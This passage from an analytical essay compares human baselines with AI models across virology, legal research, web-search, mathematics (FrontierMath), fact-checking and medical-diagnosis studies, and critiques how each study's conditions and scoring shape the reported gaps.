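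One likely reason for the smaller effect is that a written test question leaves less for the person answering to figure out. The expert who wrote it has already noticed what matters, described it in technical terms and listed the possible answers. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and then judge whether the model's advice is any good. In this trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture to one.

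Some of the skill is also physical. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because videos show how to do things that are hard to describe in writing. On the one task where the researchers could check, using the models more didn't predict success.

The trial shows that novices with only the internet can learn more than their flat scores on the written tests suggest. More than half of them completed one of the core tasks, which was more than the researchers had expected. They had weeks to practice and could see whether their attempts had worked, and by the end some were no longer really novices at that task. The trial doesn't rank a model against a person, because it included no experts and no models working alone.

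### Lawyers with research databases

The biology tests contain unusually hard questions. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, an October 2025 report on legal research, used more ordinary ones. The company, which tests AI products, collected 200 questions about US law from large law firms, choosing types that come up in everyday practice. A US law firm supplied lawyers with experience in legal research. They had two weeks to submit written answers and could use any research tool that wasn't based on generative AI.

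Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%. The lawyers who answered scored 69%, and four AI products scored between 74% and 78%.

ChatGPT could also search the web, and the three specialist AI products drew on legal databases, so the result shows little about the models' stored knowledge. It is better evidence that professionals with their own research tools can score below an AI system on questions from their own field.

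The lead of five to nine points is much smaller than the leads on the biology tests. The lawyers had good databases and familiar kinds of questions, whereas the virologists faced questions whose answers were not supposed to be online. Judging by the calculation with six statements, partial credit also brings scores closer together.

Some of the report's figures don't fit this overall result. Vals AI reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that when the lawyers won, their average margin was nine points. If those averages covered the same questions, the overall lead would be 0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9, or 21 points. The reported lead is less than half of that, so the overall scores are a safer guide than the margins on individual questions.

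The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, and had fewer answers that scored zero. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers' short, direct answers lost marks by leaving out points the graders were looking for. A client who wants a quick answer might still prefer them.

The selection of products probably favored AI. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results published. Other well-known companies did not take part. If vendors with poor results are more likely to withdraw, the published range of 74% to 78% is higher than a typical legal AI product would score.

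### Searching without AI

Researchers have tried several ways of keeping chatbots and AI-written summaries away from people who are supposed to search without AI.

Zhang and colleagues told internet-only participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which lists pages without an AI summary. They gave the tests code names to make cheating harder, and they logged every use of the models on the study's platform. They acknowledge that participants could have used a model elsewhere but argue that people paid by the hour with no bonus had little reason to.

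Hong and colleagues relied less on trust: they gave participants laptops and phones with firewalls that blocked chatbots and AI summaries. Participants were also not allowed to use email or messaging apps, and they could read online forums but not post on them. In a survey at the end, four of the 76 people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI, in at most a quarter of their sessions. This comes to about 1% of the group's sessions, and excluding those four didn't change the conclusions. The true figure could be higher, since people may underreport breaking a rule.

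Vals AI told its lawyers not to use generative AI, but such a rule is hard to enforce over two weeks, especially when vendors are adding AI features to the research tools lawyers already use.

Leaked model answers raise the human baseline, and they distort low scores most. Suppose the internet-only novices would have scored 5.1% on the virology test with their own answers, but took 10% of their answers from o3, which scored 43.8%. Their measured score would be 9.0%, nearly double the true one. The same leak among the experts would raise their score only from 22.2% to 24.4%.

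The novices' low score also limits how much they could have cheated. Even if all their own answers were wrong, at most about 12% of their answers could have come from o3, because a larger share would have pushed their score above 5.1%. Using o3 would have raised their score, so it can't explain why they did so badly.

Weak incentives have the opposite effect. If a fifth of the experts' answers had been careless and all of those were wrong, the experts would have got 27.75% of the remaining questions right, the same as the novices who had models. About half of their answers would have to have been careless for the rest to match o3's score. Poor motivation could therefore explain why the experts scored below the assisted novices, but it probably doesn't explain the models' lead.

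A bonus for correct answers encourages people to try harder, but it also tempts them to use a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues treat the lack of a bonus as a safeguard against cheating, though it may also have lowered the internet-only scores. Researchers could address both problems by paying for correct answers and having people work in a supervised room on computers that block AI, but this would cost more.

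Even strict blocking leaves pages that a model wrote or helped write. A firewall can't reliably recognize them, and participants may not be able to either. Restricting the search to pages from before a certain date would remove most of them, but also recent research that an expert would want to read.

Researchers estimating what a new model adds to what people can already do should probably leave AI answers in the search results, because an ordinary search in 2026 includes them.

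## Tests in which both the person and the model search

The open models that outscored virologists answered from stored knowledge, while the virologists could use the web. Many models can now search too, and the natural comparison for these models is a person with a browser. People still outscore them by a wide margin on some of these tests but score lower on others.

### An early contest with a shared browser

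*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared people with a model when both could search the web. OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, to use a text-only browser. At each step, the model received a written summary of the question and the current page, and replied with a single command, such as to run a Bing search, follow a link or quote a passage. After browsing, it wrote an answer of about a paragraph that cited the quoted passages. Hired people did the same job using a graphical version of the browser that showed essentially the same information.

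Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, such as why certain words are considered "bad". For each question, judges compared a person's answer with the best model's answer, both with references. They preferred the model's answer 56% of the time, with ties counting as half.

This is a small lead, and the rules favored the model. For each question, the person wrote only one answer, while the model wrote 64 and submitted the one rated highest by a second model trained on earlier human judgments. The judges considered coherence and usefulness as well as factual accuracy, and Nakano and colleagues describe the model as about level with the people on accuracy alone.

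The model did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. About 75% of its answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative, which is below human performance. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, the model replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. It could use a browser about as well as a person, but it sometimes relied on pages that a sensible person would have ignored.

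### Questions about government services

Judges' preferences only loosely measure who found the right answer. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, used questions with fixed answers instead. They collected 576 web pages from national, state or provincial, and local public bodies in the United States, Canada and Australia. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions from these pages, and two researchers checked every question against its page, leaving 4,097 questions.

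One question is how an individual can get a criminal history check in Australia. Two of the eight options are correct: applying through a police agency and applying through an accredited body. As on the virology test, an answer scores only if it includes every correct option and no incorrect ones.

Five volunteers each answered the same 150 questions, using any search engine they liked, with no time limit. They averaged 139 correct answers (92.67%). The best of the ten models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 116 right.

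| Who answered the 150 questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| People with a search engine (average of five) | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.3% |

The five people had similar scores, with a standard deviation of about three points, so the average doesn't depend on one unusually good searcher. But they came from the researchers' personal networks and worked without pay, which probably made them more careful than most people looking up something like a bus pass. Some may have read the AI-written summaries that search engines now show, since the researchers describe the participants' access as unrestricted.

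All-or-nothing scoring again makes the gap look larger than it is. If people and models judged each of the eight options independently, the human score of 92.7% would mean judging 99.1% of options correctly, and the model's 77.3% would mean judging 96.8% correctly. The model would still make more than three times as many mistakes, but a reader who saw only the 96.8% would probably consider it reliable. Whether the stricter score is fairer depends on the use. It suits tasks where a partly correct answer can fail, such as listing the documents an office requires, since someone who brings three of the four may have to come back another day.

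The comparison also restricted the models' searches more than the people's. Each model could make up to three rounds of searches and open at most ten pages per question, all through one search service, Exa, while the people had no such cap.

### Why the models failed

To find out how much of the gap came from searching, Liu and colleagues took every question a model had failed and asked it again, with search switched off and the correct page in the prompt. If the model still failed, they attributed the error to comprehension. If it succeeded, they checked the log of its first attempt to see whether it had searched and whether it had retrieved the right page.

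On average, the models did not search in 34.5% of their failures, and in another 37.6% they searched but did not retrieve the right page. The researchers attribute both kinds of failure, 72.1% of the total, to retrieval. In about a quarter of failures, the model retrieved the right page and still answered wrongly.

Only 2.3% to 4.8% of each model's failures persisted when the model was given the page. In one of these failures, GPT-5.4 was asked when a child at secondary school still qualifies for an Australian child care subsidy. The page gives two cases: children aged 13 or under, and children aged 14 to 18 with a disability. GPT-5.4 repeated both correctly, but then did not select the option for children aged 13 or under and selected one for all children aged 13 to 18 who need supervision.

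In the earlier formula, *u* is close to 1 for these models on these questions, and *f*, the chance of finding the page, limits their performance. Novices on the virology test seem to have been limited by *u* instead, since more time helped them little.

These figures also give a rough idea of how much the cap on searches lowered scores. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures on the 150 questions split the same way as the average model's. If a higher cap had fixed every search that missed the right page, its score would have risen to about 86%, still below the people's. To match them, it would also have had to search on the questions it answered from memory, which the cap did not prevent.

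The 72.1% probably overstates the role of retrieval. Some wrong answers might have changed on any second attempt. A model given the one relevant page also doesn't have to choose among ten, so answering is easier than it would be after a successful search. And a model that missed the question's source page may have found the same facts on another page.

The ten models didn't include the later GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, or any of Anthropic's larger Opus models. So the result shows that careful people beat the models of early 2026 on these questions, but a newer model could well have narrowed the gap.

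### Finding a half-remembered page

People also did well at finding an article from a vague description. *Needle in the Web* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used articles from seven websites, including Wikipedia, CNN and a site that reviews albums. For each query, a language model picked three facts from an article and made the details vague, for example by replacing a person's name with "someone". The solver had to find a single page that mentioned all three facts. The task is like trying to find an article you read last month about scientists getting proteins out of some very old fossil.

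Easy queries used facts central to the article, and hard ones used facts mentioned in passing. Experts tried 84 of the 663 queries, with 15 minutes for each, while six AI systems tried all 663.

| Difficulty | Experts, 15 minutes | Experts' average time | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 85.7% | 5 min 27 s | 58.6% |
| Medium | 78.6% | 5 min 29 s | 31.4% |
| Hard | 78.6% | 6 min 41 s | 13.7% |

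The experts barely slowed down on the hard queries and lost only seven points, while the best AI score fell by 45. A person can try one clue, skim the results, notice that they are about the wrong sort of thing and try another. Some of the AI systems instead put all three clues into a single search, or looked for a page containing the query's exact words, a search that was certain to fail because the query had been blurred.

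The systems were weak by current standards. The three commercial ones, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar, typically made only one or two searches per query. A person who stopped after two searches would probably have done badly too. The experts' scores are good evidence that people can solve these queries in a few minutes, but the size of their lead is weak evidence of how they would compare with the models of late 2026.

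### Handling a false source

A searcher also has to decide which pages to believe. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested this with four invented "worlds" containing 15,476 articles, written by GPT-5, about laws, companies and events that don't exist. Neither people nor models could answer from memory.

In the normal condition, the search tool ranked articles by relevance. In the other condition, it placed one convincing but false article at the top of the first set of results. One question asks for the maximum penalty under a fictional law on AI agents. Several articles give it as $2.5 million, while the false one cites a made-up review and says the real figure is $8.7 million.

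| Who answered | Normal search | False article at the top |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The models could make up to 100 rounds of searches and page views. GPT-5 averaged 6.5 rounds in the normal condition and 6.6 with the false article, so the conflict between sources didn't lead it to investigate further. On the penalty question, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

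The instructions don't explain the difference. The researchers told the people that some articles might be plausible but false, and they told the models to be skeptical and to compare sources.

The human figures come from only 50 questions in one of the four worlds, though. Shah and Ozgur present them as a check that the questions were solvable, not as a measure of how people compare with models. Each question also appeared in both conditions. If the same person answered it both times, they could have remembered the true answer, which would make people look better at resisting the false article than they are.

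OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.3% even without the false article. That is implausibly low for a model that can search and read, and it suggests that the setup suited some models badly. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025. Still, the trial shows that people using an unfamiliar search tool can detect a planted falsehood by checking it against other pages.

### What search adds to a model

Search can greatly raise a model's score, especially on plain facts. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) collected 8,640 four-option French quiz questions. They tested 30 open models without search, then gave two small ones a search tool.

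| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 63% |

After the same correction for blind guesses, Qwen knew about 29% of the answers without search and knew or found 72% with it, while Llama went from 35% to 51%. The researchers think the difference in gains may come from how well each model writes search queries and how much its developers prepared it to use tools. Like people, models differ in how well they search, and a model's score from memory is a poor predictor of its score with a browser.

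Mosolova and Seddah call this experiment preliminary, and the measured gains from search may be somewhat too large. In the test from memory, a program picked the option to which the model gave the highest probability, whereas the models with search had to write out an answer, so the two tests differed in more than search access. The questions also come from a public quiz website, which the search tool might have found.

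Still, anyone can look up the answers to many of the questions. All 30 models failed to name the color of the label on a bottle of Delirium Tremens, a Belgian beer, though a person can find it with one image search. The models did best on history and mathematics and worst on subjects such as music and food, where searching helps more.

The gains were smaller on the government questions, where search raised the ten models' scores by an average of ten points. Among the models with published scores from memory, Mistral Large 3 gained the most, going from 32% to 55%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only about five points, because it already scored about 73% from memory. Gemini 3 Flash apparently scored four points lower with search than without it.

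Liu and colleagues also tried typing each question word for word into the search service and giving the model the top three results. This added less than one point on average. Most of the benefit therefore came from things a skilled human searcher also does, such as rewording the query and searching again when the first search fails.

### Knowing when to look something up

A person who doesn't know an answer can look it up or leave the question blank. The studies of search and confidence found that people misjudge what they know, but someone asked for yesterday's gold price in New Delhi is unlikely to try to recall it. A model with a search tool has to make the same choice, and models make it very differently.

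For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), Pathirage and Srijomkwan wrote 200 questions about widely known facts, such as which treaty regulates the arms trade. They wrote another 200 about news from two days in November 2025, such as which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per ten grams in New Delhi on a certain day. As far as the researchers could tell, the models' training data ended before those two days. Every question included the option "not enough information".

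GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast were good at deciding when to search. They searched on more than 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the familiar ones, and both got 83% of the news questions right. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions. It got 38 of those 39 questions right, but on the other 152 it chose "not enough information" 90 times, even though it could have searched.

Mistral Small answered 42% of the news questions correctly. If it had searched on all 90 questions it left blank and been right as often as GPT-5 mini was when it searched (84%), it would have scored about 81%.

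Without a search tool, all five models in the same study left many of the news questions blank. Of the questions it failed to answer correctly, Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed on about 6% and left the rest blank, while Mistral Small guessed on about 29%. Offering "not enough information" as an option probably encouraged blanks, so the models may guess more often in ordinary use.

The models' apparent ability to recognize when they lack an answer is partly sensitivity to wording. More than half of the news questions contained a word or date hinting at recency, such as "recent" or "2025". GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98–99% of those questions, but on only 77–82% of the rest. A user who asks about a recent change without saying it is recent is therefore more likely to get an answer from the model's memory.

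Most of the models were prompted to search only for current or obscure information, but GPT-5 mini wasn't, which weakens the comparison between models. Pathirage and Srijomkwan also warn that their records of when Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku searched are unreliable.

Search rates varied even more on the government questions. Gemini 3 Flash searched on 13.5% of them, while DeepSeek V3.2 and both Claude models searched on practically all. Searching more often didn't guarantee a good score, since Claude Haiku 4.5 came last. Most of the models that sometimes skipped searching did so on questions that were easier for them. But Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 78% right when it didn't search, so it skipped searching on many questions it couldn't answer correctly without it.

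### Why people win some of these contests and lose others

People with search scored 93% on government services and about 81% on half-remembered articles, but only 15% on the Korean questions of K-BrowseComp, where GPT-5.5 scored 43%. A newer model can't explain why the human score fell so far. Results also varied for the same model. GPT-5.4 trailed people by 21 points on the government questions but beat them on LiveBrowseComp, 43% to 31%. Much of the difference must come from the questions and the rules.

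A searcher can tell from the government questions where to look. For example, the answer to a question about snow clearing in Toronto is on a single page of the city's website. Question writers for browsing tests, by contrast, remove the names that would lead to the right page. LiveBrowseComp also filtered out questions that people could solve quickly, whereas the government test and *Needle in the Web* did not.

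The number of steps also affects the comparison, because each step is another chance to fail. Suppose a person completes each step of a search with probability 0.6 and a model with probability 0.8. On a one-step question, they score 60% and 80%. On a four-step question, they score 13% and 41%, so the model's score is about three times the person's. If the person is better at each step, the person's relative lead grows with the number of steps in the same way.

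In *Needle in the Web*, all three clues describe the same page, so each one helps rule out wrong candidates without necessarily adding a step to the search. A person who has found a promising article can check it against the other clues in a minute. In questions whose clues form a chain, the searcher needs the answer to the first clue before they can use the second.

Time limits hurt people most on these multi-step questions. The experts in *Needle in the Web* took between five and seven minutes on average to find one page. Four searches of that length would take 22 to 27 minutes, so a person with half an hour for a four-step question has little time left for a failed search. The volunteers who answered the government questions had no time limit.

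For models, the nearest equivalent of a time limit is a cap on searches, but these caps seem to have mattered less than one might expect. GPT-5 used fewer than seven of its 100 permitted rounds in the invented worlds, and many of the failures on government questions involved no search at all. Models often lost in these tests because they stopped searching too early, whereas people more often lost because they ran out of time. Developers can train models to keep searching, so early stopping is likely to be overcome sooner than people's lack of time.

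## Published claims of superhuman knowledge, judged against other baselines

People often ran out of time in the web-search tests, and contestants probably did too in a mathematics contest that Epoch AI held in 2025. The contest supplied a human baseline for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of about 300 original problems. The problems range from upper-undergraduate level to ones that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

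### Forty mathematicians with the internet

About forty people took part at MIT, in eight teams of four or five. Some were undergraduates with strong competition records, and others had or were working towards a doctorate. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team.

The average team solved 19% of the problems, and most teams solved between 13% and 26%. OpenAI's o4-mini, set to medium reasoning effort, solved five, or 22%. Together, the teams solved eight different problems, or 35%, including all five that o4-mini solved. It would therefore be accurate to report either that the model beat the average team or that it solved no problem that all the teams had missed.

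Epoch AI considers 22% and 19% roughly level, because five correct answers out of 23 are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 44%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which might make a reader suspicious of an OpenAI model's score. But in preliminary tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems.

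The average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had experts in all four of the contest's advanced fields: topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. The pooled score overstates it, because it allows up to eight attempts per problem. Epoch AI's estimate for the contest therefore falls between the two, at 20–30%.

The time limit also held the teams back. If a team's members split up the problems, each problem got 47 to 59 minutes of one person's time. Epoch AI says a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the contest had a disproportionate number of hard ones. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI thinks people might well have done much better with more time.

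The prizes may also have lowered the human scores. Teams earned two points for an advanced problem, one for a general problem, and an extra point for each field in which they solved at least one problem. A team trying to win the $1,000 first prize therefore had reason to attempt hard problems in several fields, but the published percentages count all solved problems equally.

### Why the contest left out most of the knowledge

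FrontierMath covers most major branches of mathematics. The organizers thought this breadth gave models a huge advantage that had little to do with reasoning, which they most wanted to measure. They therefore picked seven general problems that a bright undergraduate could understand and 16 advanced ones that suited the participants' specialties.

Epoch AI adds in a note that, for anyone less interested in reasoning, AI systems were "very likely" already superhuman on the full test. This is plausible because a topologist given a problem in differential geometry can't learn the field in an afternoon, even if she finds a textbook online within a minute. Teams given 23 problems picked at random would probably have solved fewer than 19%, though nobody has run that contest.

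The 2025 result is close to a comparison of reasoning, because much of the model's advantage in breadth of knowledge was removed beforehand. It doesn't show whether o4-mini knew more mathematics than a human team with web search.

### From the contest to the full test

Epoch AI sorts its problems into tiers of difficulty, and the contest had a different mix of tiers from the full test. To estimate a human score on the full test, Epoch AI worked out the share of problems solved in each tier and weighted those shares by the tier's place in the full test:

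estimated score = 0.2 × Tier 1 share + 0.4 × Tier 2 share + 0.4 × Tier 3 share

The contest had so few easier problems that some of them carry enormous weight in this sum.

| Tier | Problems in the contest | Share of the full test | Value of one solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undergraduate) | 4 | 20% | 5 points |
| 2 (graduate) | 3 | 40% | 13.3 points |
| 3 (research) | 16 | 40% | 2.5 points |

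Reweighting raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30% and the pooled score from 35% to 52%. Epoch AI doubts the method because it also gives o4-mini about 37%, but the model scored 19% on the full test. The contest's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems may have been easier than usual for their tiers. Because three problems represented 40% of the test, one unusually easy problem could add 13 points.

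Epoch AI nevertheless settled on 30–50% as the most informative human baseline. That range is well above o4-mini's 19%, but the human scores are reweighted and the model's score is measured. When both are reweighted, the model's 37% falls between the humans' 30% and 52%, the same order as in the contest. If reweighting inflated every score by the same factor, the humans would have scored about 15% and 27% on the full test. I trust the order much more than any of these percentages.

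### Better scores and corrected problems

Epoch AI expected models to clearly pass the 30–50% range by the end of 2025. By October, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math* page, models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once. This pooled score has the same flaw as the pooled score for people. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that the models of the time would solve at most about 70% of the problems with repeated attempts. Epoch AI had originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty.

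The true share of problems with errors was much higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version, released on June 12, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five.

That leaves about 57% of the original Tier 1–3 problems with no known error, the same share that models had solved by October. The match is partly luck, since a problem with an error can still have a correct answer. But it suggests that models were running out of solvable problems sooner than people realized.

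If the contest problems had errors at the same rate, about ten of the 23 were faulty. A wrong answer key lowers the scores of both people and models, so the order of the scores may still be right, but the 2025 percentages are probably too low for both.

Models have since scored far above those percentages. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives Epoch AI's June 2026 scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as 87% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, a harder set that the contest didn't use. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% on Tier 4 for the model of that name. Even the generous pooled estimate of 52% is 35 points below Fable 5's score on Tiers 1 to 3, and the corrections to the problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

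A specialist with several days for each problem would be a much stronger baseline than a team with an afternoon. Even the specialist might not score close to 100%, because the audit found errors in 42% of the problems, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted them.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* called tests that experts can finish in several hours obsolete, and suggested setting some tasks that no human knows how to do. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them on a budget of $300 per problem. The human baseline is zero, the combined score of every mathematician who has tried them, with any library and any amount of time. The 3% score is stronger evidence of going beyond human knowledge than the 22% score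 in the contest.

### A fact-checker that beat crowd workers

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that language model agents "can achieve superhuman rating performance". VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact-checking* describes their system, SAFE, which uses a language model to split a long answer into separate facts. SAFE then searches Google for each fact and checks whether the results support it.

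SAFE agreed with human ratings on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times.

The raters were right in at most 24 of the 100 sampled disagreements, and disagreements made up 28% of the facts. SAFE was therefore at least roughly 15 percentage points more accurate than the raters (0.28 × (0.76 − 0.24)). If SAFE and the raters were always right when they agreed, SAFE got 93% of the facts right and the raters 79%. Both figures are upper limits, because they could also agree on a wrong answer. Because the sample of disagreements is small, the lead could be anywhere from 9 to 19 points, but even at the low end SAFE beat these raters.

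In a post reproduced by ForkLog, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, objected to the word "superhuman". Marcus said it meant only "better than an underpaid crowd worker", which made it as misleading as calling 1985 chess software superhuman. He also complained that he could find out little about the human subjects. VentureBeat agreed that a superhuman claim needs a comparison with expert fact-checkers, and asked for details of the raters' qualifications, pay and procedure. Its article doesn't report what the raters could look up.

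Other research gives Marcus some support. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how crowd workers, trained coders and language models label texts. The models agreed with the trained coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, while the crowd workers agreed with the coders less. If fact-checking is similar, a system could beat crowd workers but only match a trained person. Searchers also vary a lot in skill. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, experts with the internet scored four times as high as novices with the internet on virology questions.

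A professional who got 85% of the facts right would cut SAFE's maximum lead roughly in half, and one who got 95% right would outperform SAFE. Someone also had to decide which answer was right in each of the 100 disagreements. If the researchers did this by checking the facts themselves, they were already treating their own judgments as more accurate than SAFE's.

DeepMind's choice of raters makes sense for a narrower purpose. SAFE exists to grade thousands of statements from language models, and the realistic alternative is to hire crowd workers, who cost about 20 times as much. A laboratory deciding how to grade its models mainly needs to know whether SAFE beats those workers, but beating them doesn't show that SAFE is better than a good fact-checker.

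### Biologists with a week to search

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organization, gave its human participants much better conditions. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) tested a system called PaperQA2 on 248 multiple-choice questions about recent biology papers. Each answer appears in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. The question writers often checked drafts against Google Scholar and ChatGPT to make sure they weren't too easy.

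PaperQA2 searches for papers, ranks passages from them, and has a language model summarize the promising ones with the question in mind. It can also follow citations between papers and search again if the first search finds too little. It used 14.5 papers per question on average.

The nine human competitors had a doctorate in biology or a related science, or were studying for one. They received sets of 20 to 40 questions and had about a week for each set. They could use any online tool and any journal their institution subscribed to. The researchers asked them not to use AI but had no way to enforce this.

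PaperQA2 and the biologists could both answer "insufficient information", so Skarlinski and colleagues report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision, the share of *attempted* questions answered correctly. PaperQA2's accuracy was 66.0% and the biologists' was 67.7%, a difference well within chance. PaperQA2's precision was 85.2% and the biologists' was 73.8%. The breakdown below is calculated from these figures.

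| Out of 100 questions | PaperQA2 | Biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 66 | 68 |
| Wrong | 12 | 24 |
| No answer | 22 | 8 |

The claim that PaperQA2 is superhuman rests on its making half as many mistakes as the biologists, since it found no more answers than they did. Fewer mistakes could matter a great deal to a scientist who will build an experiment on the answer, but someone who would check the source anyway might prefer the biologists. In the K-BrowseComp trial, the people left questions blank and the model guessed, so neither people nor models are always more likely to guess.

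The biologists' precision had a standard deviation of 9.6 points, which puts PaperQA2 about 1.2 standard deviations above their average. In a group of nine, we would expect roughly one person to do at least that well. PaperQA2 therefore beat the group's average, but probably not its best biologist.

According to the paper, the humans had no restrictions, including on time, but they had reason to hurry because they were paid $3 to $12 per question. By their own estimates, this came to $50 to $100 an hour, which implies two to 14 minutes per question, or at most about 23 minutes for those who also received the $150 bonus for finishing a set. That is enough time to find and skim a paper or two, but a biologist who spent an hour on each of the 24 questions she got wrong might well overtake PaperQA2 on both measures.

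The developers also used the questions to design PaperQA2, so they could have tuned it to this test. To check, they wrote 101 new questions after most of the engineering was done, and PaperQA2's accuracy on these didn't differ significantly from its accuracy on the first 147.

The result shows little about stored knowledge. All but one of the search-based systems in the study beat the leading models working without search. Nobody tested biologists from memory. A person who hasn't read the one relevant paper can only guess, so comparing the systems with unaided biologists would have produced a far larger lead but a much less interesting claim.

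FutureHouse's other comparison used a weaker baseline, the Wikipedia articles that volunteers had written by 2024. PaperQA2 wrote articles about 240 human genes that already had full Wikipedia articles, and biologists graded a sample of 375 statements without knowing their origin. Sources supported 86.1% of the cited statements in PaperQA2's articles and 71.2% of those in Wikipedia's. Each PaperQA2 article took about eight minutes and cost $4.48. The comparison included no articles by biologists paid to spend a day on each.

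On the third task, finding contradictions between papers, the experts appeared to do better than PaperQA2. Given the same passages, they agreed with each other on 75.5% of claims and with PaperQA2 on 60.4%. The researchers suspect that the system was overconfident.

### Doctors without their references

Microsoft's 2025 study of diagnosis put much tighter limits on its human participants. The company announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) that its system had diagnosed up to 85% of difficult published cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians.

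*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The cases come from the same series that McDuff and colleagues used to test AMIE. The participant starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals a finding only when the participant asks for it. Each test has a price, which discourages participants from ordering everything.

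Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors who debate what to do next. One tracks the most likely diseases, and another argues against the leading diagnosis. The physicians were 21 generalists from the US and the UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, and each worked alone.

| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
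| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The best physician scored 41%. The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, while the models' scores cover all 304. But Nori and colleagues found that the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorization doesn't explain the lead. The debating panel doesn't explain it either, since o3 scored 78.6% without it.

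The physicians could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues explain that the cases are online, so a physician could have found the answer by searching, and that some search engines now show AI-written summaries. King and Nori add that working without colleagues, textbooks or AI allowed "a fair comparison to raw human performance".

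The clinicians Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) argued in *AI vs doctors* that the Microsoft study left out much of real practice, including access to textbooks and colleagues. The Microsoft researchers had largely conceded this, listing the ban among their paper's limitations and calling the physicians' score a first-order approximation.

The worry about leaked answers is a good reason to ban the open web, but not a textbook, which can't contain the answer to a case published the following year. Microsoft could have given physicians a single reference work, as Lipner and colleagues did in their certification exam trial. Measuring raw performance is a more consistent reason for the ban, because MAI-DxO wasn't permitted to search either. On that reading, the study is a matched comparison of what a model and a generalist can do without looking anything up.

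References would probably have helped the physicians, but not enough to bring them close to MAI-DxO's 79.9%. In McDuff's trial, doctors corrected 19% of their wrong answers and changed 11% of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, the physicians' accuracy would rise from 19.9% to about 33%. To match MAI-DxO, they would have had to correct three quarters of their wrong answers and keep all their right ones. This estimate is crude, because McDuff's doctors saw the whole case at once and could list ten diagnoses, but only a large error would reverse the result.

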